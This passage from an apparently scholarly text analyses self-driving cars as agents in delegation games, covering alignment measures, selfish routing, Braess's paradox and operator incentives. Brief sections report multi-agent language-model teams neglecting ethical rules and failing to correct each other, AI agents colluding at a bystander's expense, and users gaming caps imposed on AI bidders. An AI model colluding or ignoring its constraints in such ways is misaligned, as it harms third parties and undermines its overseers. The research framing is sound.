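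The theorem's bound is loose because of the misalignment term. Alignment is a single number covering all four outcomes, and it doesn't show which of them the car and the passenger disagree about. So the theorem has to allow for the worst case, in which they disagree only about the two outcomes it compares.

Because every payoff is known, we can calculate exactly how much of the loss comes from misalignment. If the cars moved from the jam to BA, the changes in their scores, converted at the calibration ratios, would be worth −0.33 points to the first passenger and 2.94 to the second, an average of 1.31. The passengers would actually gain 2 and 3 points, an average of 2.5. The difference of 1.19 is the loss from misalignment, nearly all of it due to the first car. The theorem's upper bound on this loss is more than twice as large.

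One way to divide the loss attributes a little under half to wrong objectives and a little over half to poor coordination. The appendix's norm would give a similar split of 1.17 and 1.33. But the split doesn't predict how much of the loss a repair would recover. The earlier comparison of repairs showed that correcting the first car's objective recovers the whole loss, and that cooperation alone can do so too if the cars settle on BA. The two faults overlap, so the gains from fixing each one separately needn't add up to the total loss. An engineer deciding what to fix first would learn more from testing each repair than from the split.

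The cars make no errors here, and small errors wouldn't change the calculation. The appendix shows that the jam is still the worst result for the cars if at least one of them has an individual capability of 0.8 or more. But Sourbut, Hammond and Wood prove that in other games, agents that fall only slightly short of their best responses can end up close to the worst possible welfare, even when the game's true equilibrium is ideal for everyone.

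### Tests on random games

A limit that fails in one small game might still be informative in others. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood tested how welfare depends on each measure in random delegation games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time, held the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 new games at each step. In each game, they found the outcomes consistent with the agents' capabilities and recorded the principals' average welfare over those outcomes.

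Welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment also capped the principals' welfare, however high the other three measures were.

They repeated the test with the other measures fixed at five levels from 0 to 1, and with games of up to about 1,000 outcomes. The general pattern held, but the theoretical limits were looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. The two-car game is small, but a loose limit is unsurprising there because its collective capability is 0 and one car is badly aligned.

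Another set of 100,000 simulated games isolated the effect of calibration. When the ratios were unequal, principals could lose welfare even though their agents were perfectly aligned and had no welfare regret of their own. Sourbut notes in his post that the worst simulated losses came quite close to the theoretical limit, so the theorem is fairly tight for some games.

None of these games modeled a road network. The researchers drew the payoffs at random and then adjusted them to set the alignment, but they did not build in congestion, which would make a choice worse as more players took it. They also left out randomized strategies, because no method could find all the approximate equilibria that involve them in larger games. The results support the claim that all four measures matter in general, but the finding that alignment matters more than capability may not carry over to traffic, where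 coordinating many cars is much of the difficulty.

A further experiment tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from limited data. It used 100 random games with between 10 and 10,000 outcomes each. The observer saw a sample of outcomes along with the payoffs of every agent and principal. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. An observer can estimate alignment by comparing payoffs in the sampled outcomes, but judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved.

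The proposed estimate for collective capability divides the lowest welfare observed when the agents act together by the highest. It is only an upper limit, and it requires non-negative payoffs. If our two cars jam every time, the lowest and highest are both 3, so the estimate is 1, the best possible score, even though their true collective capability is 0. If AB and BA also appeared in the data, the estimate would still fall only to 3/4.

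Estimating alignment would also fail on the same data, because if every observed trip involves a jam, nobody can tell whether the first passenger would have preferred the beachfront.

### One car each, and passengers who only sit there

The model allows only one car per passenger, gives passengers no actions, and takes everyone's payoffs as known. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood call for better ways to infer the measures from data. Sourbut adds that some systems may have preferences that no set of scores describes well, and that the number of outcomes can be enormous. Thirty cars choosing between two roads can produce more than a billion outcomes.

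Chains of delegation are one way to go beyond the case of one car per passenger. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics with AI agents, traces each agent in a chain back to the person it ultimately serves. Such a chain could run from a car to the routing software that directs it, then to the taxi operator that relies on the software, and finally to the passenger. But the chain still ends in a single person, while a taxi company's routing software serves thousands.

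In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) lets principals choose what to tell their agents. Dube proves that the most a person can gain by misdescribing their wishes equals the difference between their payoff after an honest description and the highest payoff any description could get them. Suppose the first passenger says truthfully that they mildly prefer the beachfront, and the car takes the autobahn anyway. If claiming to hate highways would send the car to the beachfront, the passenger gains 2 points by lying. If no description would do that, the passenger gains nothing by lying, but only because they have no influence over the route.

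The same result applies to restrictions that designers put on an agent. In one of Dube's examples, a rule caps an automated bidder at 40% of the value its owner reports, when the best bid would be 50% of the true value. The owner can undo the rule by overstating the value by 25%. Dube also tested language models from five companies under an imposed cap, and with every model, exaggerated reports could do better than honest ones. Cars may be different, but if passengers learn to exaggerate, their settings become poor evidence of what they want, and individual alignment becomes harder to measure.

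A passenger might also reasonably accept a car that isn't fully aligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers one person's decision whether to delegate. It argues that an agent's better information or wider range of options can outweigh some misalignment in a particular task, but that delegating everything would require nearly perfect alignment. The welfare regret in Theorem 1 compares the jam with the best possible outcome, not with what would happen if the passengers drove themselves, so it doesn't measure whether they are better off delegating.

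Alignment may change when agents work together, but the delegation model treats it as a fixed property of each car and its passenger. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single language-model agents with teams of them on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams achieved more of their business goals but followed their behaviour rules less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked the overall ethical constraints, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. The results suggest that an alignment score from testing an agent alone may not hold in a group, though the study did not involve cars choosing roads.

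Better cooperation can also do harm. Sourbut notes that it relies on much the same abilities as collusion, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a separate risk alongside miscoordination and conflict. For example, two cars could reach a collective capability of 1 by holding up a cyclist who isn't a player in the game.

### Adding up different people's payoffs

Every welfare figure so far comes from adding one person's points to another's, so the measured loss can depend on the units and starting points of those scores. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) shows that a cost common to everyone can distort the price of anarchy. Suppose all the drivers on Pigou's roads first spend nine minutes reaching the fork. They still waste 250 driver-minutes in total, but the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 10,000/9,750, or about 1.03. The paper proposes comparing savings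 instead, measured from the highest cost each traveller would accept. Collective capability avoids this particular distortion because it compares differences in welfare, so the same amount added to every score cancels out.

The choice of units is harder to avoid. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) argues that nobody can fully assess the loss from decentralized choices without some way to compare utilities between people. Where no comparison is possible, the paper uses Nash social welfare, which multiplies the players' payoffs instead of adding them. By this measure, AB and BA tie at 12 for the two cars. If the first car's software doubles all its scores, they still tie, at 24, whereas the same doubling would make the ordinary average favour AB. However, multiplying requires an agreed zero point for each player, and it can't account for the passenger on the way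 to hospital having more at stake. Traffic models usually add up minutes instead, which gives everyone the same unit and treats a minute as equally valuable to all of them.

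## When does selfish routing slow down a whole road network?

Even if every car and its passenger want only a quick trip, the cars still delay each other. On Pigou's two roads, this made the average trip a third longer than necessary. Most city trips use many roads, so a car that changes route may speed up some people and slow down others on every stretch.

Models of road networks divide the roads into links between junctions. Each link has a delay function, which gives its travel time for any amount of traffic, and the length of a trip is the sum of the travel times on its links. Routing is selfish when each driver takes the quickest route available, given the routes everyone else is taking.

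### Why drivers eventually stop switching

To prove that drivers who switch routes one at a time eventually reach an equilibrium, Rosenthal assigned every traffic pattern a number, which game theorists now call its potential.

To calculate the potential of a road, imagine its cars arriving one at a time, and add up the travel time that each would face on arrival. Suppose a road takes one minute per car on it. Three cars then contribute 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 minutes to the potential, although their actual travel time adds up to 9. For a whole network, with fₑ cars on road e and a delay function cₑ, the potential is

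Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(fₑ)].

When a driver leaves a road, that road's sum loses its last term, which equals the time the driver was spending there. The sum for the driver's new road gains a term equal to the time the driver will spend on it. The potential therefore changes by the same amount as the driver's own travel time.

As Roughgarden (2007) explains in *Routing Games*, a finite number of drivers with a finite number of routes can form only finitely many traffic patterns, so some pattern has the lowest potential. No driver can shorten their trip by switching routes from that pattern, because doing so would lower the potential further. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium in which each driver picks one route. A series of switches that each shorten the switching driver's trip also can't lead back to an earlier pattern, because every such switch lowers the potential.

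The potential also helps explain the jam in the two-car game. The cars there have scores instead of travel times, so improvements raise the potential. The potential is 6 + 3 = 9 when both cars take the autobahn, 6 + 2 = 8 when they split up, and 2 + 0 = 2 when both take the beachfront. Cars that keep improving their own scores therefore end up jammed on the autobahn, where the potential is highest, although their combined score is 6 there and 8 when they split up.

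Rosenthal's result requires every player to add the same amount of traffic. Roughgarden gives a two-player network that has no equilibrium of this kind, where each player uses a single route and one sends twice as much traffic as the other. But if delays grow linearly with traffic, an equilibrium exists even when players differ in size.

For a continuous flow of traffic, the sum for each road becomes the area under its delay curve. Roughgarden shows that all equilibria of such a flow have the same total travel time, so the price of anarchy doesn't depend on which equilibrium the drivers reach.

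### How much time selfish routing can waste

A linear delay function has the form ax + b, where b is a fixed time and ax is proportional to the traffic x. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that with linear delays and continuous traffic, the price of anarchy is never more than 4/3. This limit holds for any number of roads and any mix of origins and destinations. Pigou's two-road network reaches it, so a more complicated network with linear delays can't have a higher price of anarchy.

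A later version of the proof compares the equilibrium with the system optimum in two steps. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and f* the traffic on it in the optimum.

First, if every road's travel time were frozen at its equilibrium value, all drivers would already be on their quickest routes, so moving them to the routes that are optimal for the whole network couldn't reduce total travel time.

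When travel times then adjust, a road that has lost traffic speeds up, and its remaining drivers save a(f − f*) · f* in total. This saving is largest when f* is half of f. It then equals af²/4, which is at most a quarter of the total time drivers spent on that road in equilibrium. The optimum can therefore save at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, so total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Pigou's narrow road reaches this limit because its delay has no fixed part and the optimum removes half of its traffic.

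Real roads slow down more abruptly. Traffic engineers commonly use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which the delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. Suppose Pigou's narrow road takes (x/1000)⁴ minutes when x drivers use it. All 1,000 drivers still take it and spend a minute each. In the optimum, 331 of them take the wide road instead, and the other 669 arrive in a fifth of a minute. Total travel time falls from 1,000 driver-minutes to 465, so the price of anarchy is 2.15. No network with such delays can have a higher one, according to *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020).

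With a tenth power instead of a fourth, the same calculation gives a ratio of 3.5, which grows without limit as the power increases. On a road with a steep delay curve, removing a minority of the cars gives everyone else a fast trip, but no driver gains by being in that minority. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) adds that the loss also has no limit if a road's travel time goes to infinity as traffic approaches capacity.

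Roughgarden shows that these limits depend only on the shape of the delay curves. For nearly any family of curves, some version of Pigou's two-road network comes as close as you like to the worst case.

### Why individual cars can do worse than a stream

When each car is large enough to affect travel times, the limit for linear delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2. Roughgarden illustrates the higher limit with four cars and three towns, U, V and W. One-way roads run from U to V, from U to W, from V to W and from W to V, and each takes one minute for each car using it. The roads from V and W back to U take no time.

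| Car | Trip | Direct route | Time if all go direct | Detour | Time if all take detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | U to V | U–V | 1 | U–W–V | 3 |
| Second | U to W | U–W | 1 | U–V–W | 3 |
| Third | V to W | V–W | 1 | V–U–W | 2 |
| Fourth | W to V | W–V | 1 | W–U–V | 2 |

If all four cars go direct, each has a road to itself and their trips take 4 minutes in total. If all four take detours, the total is 10 minutes, but no car can shorten its trip by switching alone. The first car, for example, would join two others on the road from U to V and still need 3 minutes.

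Total travel time in an equilibrium is at most 5/2 of the optimal total. The proof uses the fact that no driver in an equilibrium would gain by switching to their route in the optimum. If a road carries f cars in the equilibrium and f* in the optimum, a driver who switched onto it would face the travel time for f + 1 cars. Adding up these comparisons for all drivers gives a term proportional to f* · (f + 1) for each road. Because f and f* are whole numbers, f* · (f + 1) is never more than 5/3 of f*² plus 1/3 of f². The equilibrium total is therefore at most 5/3 of the optimal total plus 1/3 of itself, which gives the 5/2 bound.

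The extra car in f + 1 accounts for the difference from continuous traffic. A single car in a stream does not noticeably slow a road, but when there are only four cars, one car switching roads can slow its new road enough that the switch isn't worthwhile.

The four-car example is fragile, however. The detours form only a weak equilibrium, since any one car could switch without losing time. If one did, the others would find quicker routes in turn until all four were going direct, which is also an equilibrium. With steeper delays, the limit for individual cars rises much faster than the limit for a stream. Roughgarden estimates that the limit for individual cars grows roughly as pᵖ when delays rise with the pth power of traffic.

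### A new road that lengthens every trip

Selfish drivers use Pigou's roads inefficiently. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess found in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make selfish drivers' trips slower.

Suppose 4,000 drivers have two routes to work. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes with x drivers on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

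The city then opens a shortcut from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, which takes practically no time to drive. A narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always quicker than a wide one. Everyone therefore takes the shortcut between the two narrow roads, and every trip now takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to either old route would need 85 minutes.

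Unlike the two-car game, this is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Using the shortcut is each player's best choice whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody used it.

If a planner let only 500 drivers use the shortcut, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened. Those 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the other drivers in 67.5, so the others would all want to use it too.

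With linear delays, a new road can't increase total travel time by more than a third. The old traffic pattern is still possible after the road opens, so the new optimum is at least as good as the old equilibrium, and the 4/3 limit keeps the new equilibrium within a third of that optimum. Roughgarden's version of the example reaches this limit, where trips lengthen from 1.5 units of time to 2.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, looked for such roads in models of the main roads of Boston, London and New York. They simulated heavy traffic from one point to another in each city and closed one road at a time. Most closures made trips longer, but six in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York made them shorter. They acknowledge that the list would change with other start and end points, so it doesn't tell a city which roads to close. Traffic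 around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that was due to Braess's paradox, because some people may have stopped making the trip by car.

### How large the loss is in real cities

Youn and colleagues also calculated the price of anarchy for their three cities. It peaked at 1.30 in Boston, 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. The Boston figure was for 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common, a volume they considered realistic.

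These are peak values, and the model's assumptions tend to make losses large. All the traffic in each city travels from one origin to one destination, and delays grow with the tenth power of traffic instead of the usual fourth.

Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, found a much smaller loss in Sioux Falls, whose road network is a standard test case in transport research. They modelled trips between 528 pairs of places, mostly with delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic. At the city's median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour, the price of anarchy was 1.005, so the best possible routing would save about half a percent of travel time. They also describe an earlier study of thousands of commuting students in Singapore, whose upper estimate of the price of anarchy there was between 1.11 and 1.22.

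Such results are far below the theoretical limit of 2.15. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* points out that even a ratio of 2 would be implausible, since better routing could then double the average commuter's speed. The paper argues that Pigou's example lacks a natural feature of real traffic, and that excluding such networks allows stronger guarantees.

Nobody can observe the system optimum, so even a price of anarchy based on real data depends partly on a model. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, a different paper with the same main title, started with average speeds for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. They inferred from these speeds how many vehicles were on each road, then searched for delay functions and a set of trips that would make this traffic a user equilibrium. They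 used these to calculate the optimum. The method assumes that drivers were already on their quickest routes. If they weren't, because of habit or poor information, some of the error would end up in the estimated delay functions.

The amount of traffic matters a great deal. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019), Boston, London and New York all show a similar pattern. The ratio is 1 in light traffic, goes up and down at intermediate levels, and returns to 1 as traffic gets heavier. Pigou's original roads produce a simple version of this pattern:

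| Drivers | Total time in equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 750 | 562.5 | 500 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1.14 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,750 | 1.05 |
| 25,000 | 25,000 | 24,750 | 1.01 |

With 500 drivers or fewer, the best routing puts everyone on the narrow road, and drivers choose that road on their own. With 25,000, nearly everyone has to take the wide road, whether drivers choose their own routes or someone else assigns them.

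Youn and colleagues explain why selfish routing adds little delay in very light or very heavy traffic, for any network where the delay on a road carrying traffic x is ax + b. Selfish drivers settle into the flows that minimize the potential, which is the sum of ½ax² + bx over all roads. A planner would minimize total travel time, the sum of ax² + bx. In very light traffic, the bx terms dominate, and they are the same in both sums, so drivers choose nearly the same routes the planner would. The routes also nearly match in very heavy traffic, where the squared terms dominate, because the planner's squared terms are exactly twice the drivers' and doubling a sum doesn't change where it is lowest. In between, the two kinds of term are similar in size, and the routes can differ because the drivers and the planner weight the terms differently.

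Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic in every network whose delays are polynomials, such as the fourth-power formula. They also constructed a network where it never settles at 1. The network has three parallel roads whose delay curves keep alternating between faster and slower growth, however light or heavy the traffic gets. Real roads are unlikely to behave that way.

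A ratio near 1 in heavy traffic means that rerouting could cut total travel time by only a small fraction. Trips may still be terribly slow, and selfish routing may waste as much time as it does in lighter traffic. On Pigou's roads, it wastes 250 driver-minutes whether there are 1,000 drivers or 25,000.

### When a self-driving car takes up less road

The analysis so far applies whether people or computers pick the routes, as long as each car takes the quickest one. Self-driving cars could still change the traffic, because cars that communicate may be able to follow each other more closely than human drivers can. A road's capacity would then depend on its mix of self-driving and human-driven cars.

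Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, study mixed traffic in which both kinds of car route selfishly. If a road has capacity m with only human drivers and M with only self-driving cars, its capacity when a share α of the cars drive themselves is

C(α) = mM / (αm + (1 − α)M).

Research suggests that a road could carry up to three times as many cars an hour if all of them were self-driving and connected than if all were human-driven. If a road has room for 1,000 human-driven cars an hour or 3,000 self-driving ones, an even mix has a capacity of 1,500. Making half the cars self-driving therefore brings only a quarter of the possible gain in capacity.

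The travel time on a road comes from the Bureau of Public Roads formula, with each kind of car measured against its own capacity:

travel time = a · [1 + γ · (human-driven cars/m + self-driving cars/M)^β],

where a is the time on an empty road, and γ and β set how sharply traffic slows it down. In effect, a self-driving car counts as m/M of a human-driven one. Mehr and Horowitz assume that this fraction is never more than 1. A cautious car that left larger gaps than people do would count as more than one human driver, and the benefits below would turn into costs.

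If everyone has the same origin and destination, and m/M is the same on every road, self-driving cars can't increase the total delay. Replacing human drivers with them has the same effect on travel times as removing some of the traffic, and with a single origin and destination, less traffic never makes trips longer.

The guarantee fails when some roads gain more capacity than others. Mehr and Horowitz show this with a Braess network that has two narrow roads, two wide roads and a shortcut, where self-driving cars increase the shortcut's capacity the most. They state that its capacity doubles, but their published total delays match a fiftyfold increase. The table below therefore gives several cases, all calculated from their network with six units of traffic.

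| Gain on the shortcut | Gain on the other roads | Trip with only human drivers | Trip with only self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | None | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Twofold | About a tenth | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Threefold | About a tenth | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| Fiftyfold | About a tenth | 84.1 | 90.4 |

In the first case, traffic on the shortcut rises from 1.73 units to 2 because the shortcut has become quicker. The extra cars crowd the narrow roads at either end, and every trip takes longer. If the city closed the shortcut, travel time would fall to 83.

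Mehr and Horowitz conclude that delay can rise even if every road gains some capacity. That holds for a threefold or fiftyfold gain on the shortcut, but in their example where the shortcut's capacity doubles, a gain of a tenth on the other roads is enough to make trips slightly shorter. The paradox therefore occurs only when some roads gain much more capacity than others. Self-driving cars might create such a difference if, for example, they could drive close together on a motorway but not on streets with junctions and pedestrians.

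### Who gains from the extra capacity

Different origins and destinations can cause the same problem even when m/M is equal everywhere. In another of Mehr and Horowitz's examples, people travel between three towns. The direct road from the first to the third is slow, so some drivers go through the second. Only people going from the first town to the second get self-driving cars, and four of these cars take up as much room as one human-driven car. The trip times in the table are calculated from the example.

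| Trip | Travellers | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town to second | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Second town to third | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| First town to third | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| All, total time | 127 | 10,676 | 10,829 |

The self-driving cars free up space on the road to the second town. More drivers bound for the third town then go that way, adding to the traffic on the next road, where 90 people were already travelling. The owners of self-driving cars cut their travel time almost in half, but the largest group, none of whom own one, lose more time in total than everyone else gains. Mehr and Horowitz suggest that this could happen if a wealthy neighbourhood adopted self-driving cars first.

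The total rises by only 1.4% here. In any network where m/M is the same on every road and delays are linear, self-driving cars provably can't raise the total delay by more than a third, no matter who gets them. This is the same 4/3 limit as for selfish routing, because both proofs use the same comparison of frozen travel times.

Mixed traffic is also harder to predict. With only human drivers, the total delay in equilibrium is unique. If m/M differs between roads, the same cars making the same trips can settle into several equilibria with different total delays, depending on which roads the self-driving cars use. A city may therefore be unable to predict travel times even if it knows exactly how many people own self-driving cars.

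### Cars with different beliefs about traffic

All of these models assume that drivers know the true travel times. Cars with different sensors and maps may not know them, even if they all want the quickest route. Wrong beliefs can shorten trips. If every car in the example with 4,000 drivers believed that the shortcut took 30 minutes, nobody would use it, and trips would take 65 minutes instead of 80.

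Brown and Das model a car that can switch between human driving, driver assistance, remote operation and full autonomy. Each mode picks the next road using its own estimate of the quickest route, and these estimates differ. A traffic control system tries to reduce total travel time in the network. At each junction, it can choose which mode controls the car, but not which road the car takes. Over many junctions, it learns which modes tend to choose roads that reduce total travel time, and gives them control more often.

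In simulations on several real road networks, this consistently reduced congestion, most of all when the roads were crowded. But the simulations involve one vehicle and the control system, which is assumed to have accurate traffic data from roadside sensors. They don't show what would happen if thousands of cars switched modes at once and each changed the travel times that the others were estimating.

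## Why would a car's objective differ from its passenger's?

A self-driving car with perfect traffic data can still take a road that its passenger dislikes. Its software may optimize for something easier to measure than the passenger's wishes, usually the shortest predicted trip, or it may follow limits that suit the operator or protect other people. A driverless taxi also drives many of its miles empty, when there are no passenger's wishes to follow.

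### How often people take the fastest route

A car that minimises travel time may not share its passenger's objective, since the routes people choose when they drive themselves suggest they care about more than time. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS devices in the cars of Minneapolis–St Paul residents for up to 13 weeks and used the speeds of those cars to work out the fastest route for each trip. Only 34% of trips followed it exactly, or 40% if up to a tenth of the route could differ. Commutes are more telling, because many short trips have only one sensible route. Only 13.5% of commutes followed the fastest route exactly, and 21.7% did with the same leeway.

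Taxis in Shenzhen, China, behaved similarly. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (Yildirimoglu and Kahraman, 2018) found that 28% of trips with passengers followed the fastest route exactly, and 38% did with 10% leeway. Taxi drivers know their city, so ignorance is a weaker explanation there, but they also have their own interests, and a metered fare can reward a detour. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) gives a typical range of 40% to 60%, which is a little high, since one of the two studies it cites for that range is Zhu and Levinson's.

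Most of these departures add little time. In Minneapolis–St Paul, about half of all trips were within 30 seconds of the fastest route's time, and almost 90% were within five minutes. A car that always took the fastest route would rarely save its passenger much time, but it would often use a road the passenger wouldn't have picked.

Research reviewed by Zhu and Levinson found that drivers also care about tolls, stops, traffic lights, reliability and how a road looks. *Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (2024) gives the example of a driver who leaves the recommended route for a scenic riverbank road, much as the first passenger in the two-car game would.

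Drivers don't always choose the routes their stated preferences suggest, so asking them isn't enough to determine what they want. In a web survey described in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019), drivers named speed as the factor they considered most. But when they picked a route home from work on a mock navigation screen, 49.1% picked the most fuel-efficient route and only 18.4% the fastest.

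Some detours are mistakes. A driver who took one after misjudging travel times would be glad if a car corrected the error, but a driver who took it for the view would not, and their GPS tracks could look identical. Kim and colleagues assume that each driver takes the route with the lowest perceived cost, and train a neural network to infer those costs from the routes people took. Many sets of costs lead to the same route, so the researchers add a penalty that keeps the estimates close to average travel times. A car that learns from its owner's past trips has the same difficulty. It may copy a route correctly but be unable to infer which alternative its owner would prefer when that road closes.

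Varied tastes can also reduce congestion. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 drivers on Pigou's roads dislike the narrow road enough to spend an extra half-minute avoiding it. They take the wide road, the other 700 get through the narrow one in 0.7 minutes, and total travel time is 790 driver-minutes. If self-driving cars minimise only travel time, all 1,000 take the narrow road and the total returns to 1,000. The 300 still travel for a minute, but now on a road they dislike, and everyone else's trip takes 18 seconds longer.

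The earlier models of selfish routing still have some use. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman found that user equilibrium failed to reproduce most individual trips in Shenzhen but matched the amount of traffic across the city's network much better.

### What a minute is worth

Even passengers who care only about time and money differ in how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. Economists call this amount the value of travel time. For appraising road projects, the US Department of Transportation sets it at about half of hourly household income for local personal trips and at full hourly pay for business trips.

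Small, Winston and Yan (2005), in *Uncovering the Distribution of Motorists' Preferences for Travel Time and Reliability*, studied commuters in California who could pay a toll to use uncongested express lanes. They estimated from the commuters' choices that the median value of time was about $21 an hour, but it varied widely between commuters. Software that assumed the same value of time for everyone would pay tolls for some people who would rather wait, and leave others in traffic who would rather pay.

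The commuters also valued reliability, which average travel time doesn't measure. Suppose one route always takes 20 minutes, and another takes 15 minutes on four days out of five and 35 on the fifth. The second averages 19 minutes, so software that minimises expected time picks it, but a passenger with a flight to catch would probably prefer the first.

People may also care less about saving time when they don't have to drive, because they can read, work or sleep. Kolarova, Steck and Bahamonde-Birke (2019), in *Assessing the Effect of Autonomous Driving on Value of Travel Time Savings*, asked people in Germany to choose between hypothetical trips. For commutes, the value of saving time was 41% lower in a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one. It did not change significantly for leisure and shopping trips. Respondents were imagining cars they had never used, so the size of the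 effect is uncertain.

If people value saved time anywhere near 41% less as passengers than as drivers, software tuned to the habits of human drivers would put too much weight on saving time. At $21 an hour, saving ten minutes is worth $3.50, enough to justify a $3 toll. With a 41% reduction, it is worth about $2.07, which is less than the toll. A relaxed passenger also has less reason to leave a crowded road, although the car delays everyone else on it just as much.

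### A safety rule that lengthens trips

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It had begun returning to freeways in July, less than four months earlier. A spokesperson called the restriction temporary but gave no end date (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The cars were still off the freeways on November 30, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

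Passengers' trips can take longer when Waymo's cars avoid freeways. In *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024), the company wrote that a trip from Phoenix's airport to northern Scottsdale "can be 50% faster" by freeway. A 30-minute freeway ride would then take an hour on city streets if "50% faster" means half the time, or 45 minutes if it means one and a half times the speed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, expected airport trips to be affected most. In remarks repeated in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), he said passengers can reach San Francisco's airport on surface streets, "but it's not a lot of fun".

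The car would have to avoid the freeway even if its software had an exact measure of how much the passenger wanted to take it. The department's stated concern was the danger to construction workers, who have no say in the route, though passengers may be safer too. A car can therefore go against its passenger's wishes without being badly designed.

A ban removes a choice from the car and leaves its preferences alone, and the effect on passengers depends on which cars it covers. In the two-car game, the possibilities are easy to calculate:

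| Cars barred from the autobahn | Outcome | First passenger | Second passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | AA | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Both | BB | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Only the first | BA | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only the second | AB | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Barring both cars moves the jam to the beachfront and makes the average worse. Barring only the first gives both passengers their favourite outcome, because it forces that car onto the road its passenger wanted. California's rule covered one company's cars and left everyone else on the freeway, so it resembles the last two rows more than the second row. Most Waymo passengers who had hoped for the freeway are presumably like the second passenger in the last row, stuck on the slower road while somebody else has more room on the fast one.

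### What the operator pays for

A detour doesn't raise Waymo's fare, so the company bears the extra cost. That gives it a good reason to finish trips quickly, which is largely in the passenger's interest too. But an operator also pays for distance, energy and wear.

Suppose a freeway route takes 20 minutes and covers 12 miles, while a street route takes 23 minutes and covers 7. If a car costs its operator 30 cents a mile and 20 cents a minute, the freeway trip costs $7.60 and the street trip $6.70. An operator that minimised its own costs would take the streets and save 90 cents. A passenger who values time at $21 an hour would lose $1.05 from the extra three minutes, more than the operator saves. A passenger who values time at $10 an hour would lose 50 cents, so a small discount could leave both the passenger and the operator better off.

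An operator also gains by ending a trip close to its next customer. If that customer is waiting to the north, the operator does better to drop the current passenger on the north side of a junction, even if the passenger then has to cross it. In Tech Brew (2023), a Waymo representative said that a route depends partly on traffic and on which side of the road the passenger wants to get out, but couldn't explain exactly why a car might make four left turns instead of one right. Waymo tells riders on its help pages that its cars choose the pickup and dropoff spots they can navigate best, which may mean a short walk.

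These numbers are invented and aren't evidence that Waymo makes its passengers' trips longer to save itself money. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because the company names some of the factors in its routing but doesn't publish how much weight it gives each one.

### Miles with nobody on board

Taxis drive empty while they wait for a request and on the way to a pickup. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's cars carried a passenger for 53.6% of the 86 million miles the company reported to California's regulator from August 2023 to December 2025. That share was 36% in the first month of service and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025, which leaves roughly 43% to 45% of miles empty.

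Abdelhalim compares this with an earlier estimate of more than 40% for Uber and Lyft, so the two services look roughly equal. The comparison is with ride-hailing, although Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, described it as a comparison with normal taxis. Abdelhalim told Smith that he wasn't surprised. A company has to send its cars out from a depot and spread them over the city, whereas Uber and Lyft drivers start from home and are already spread out.

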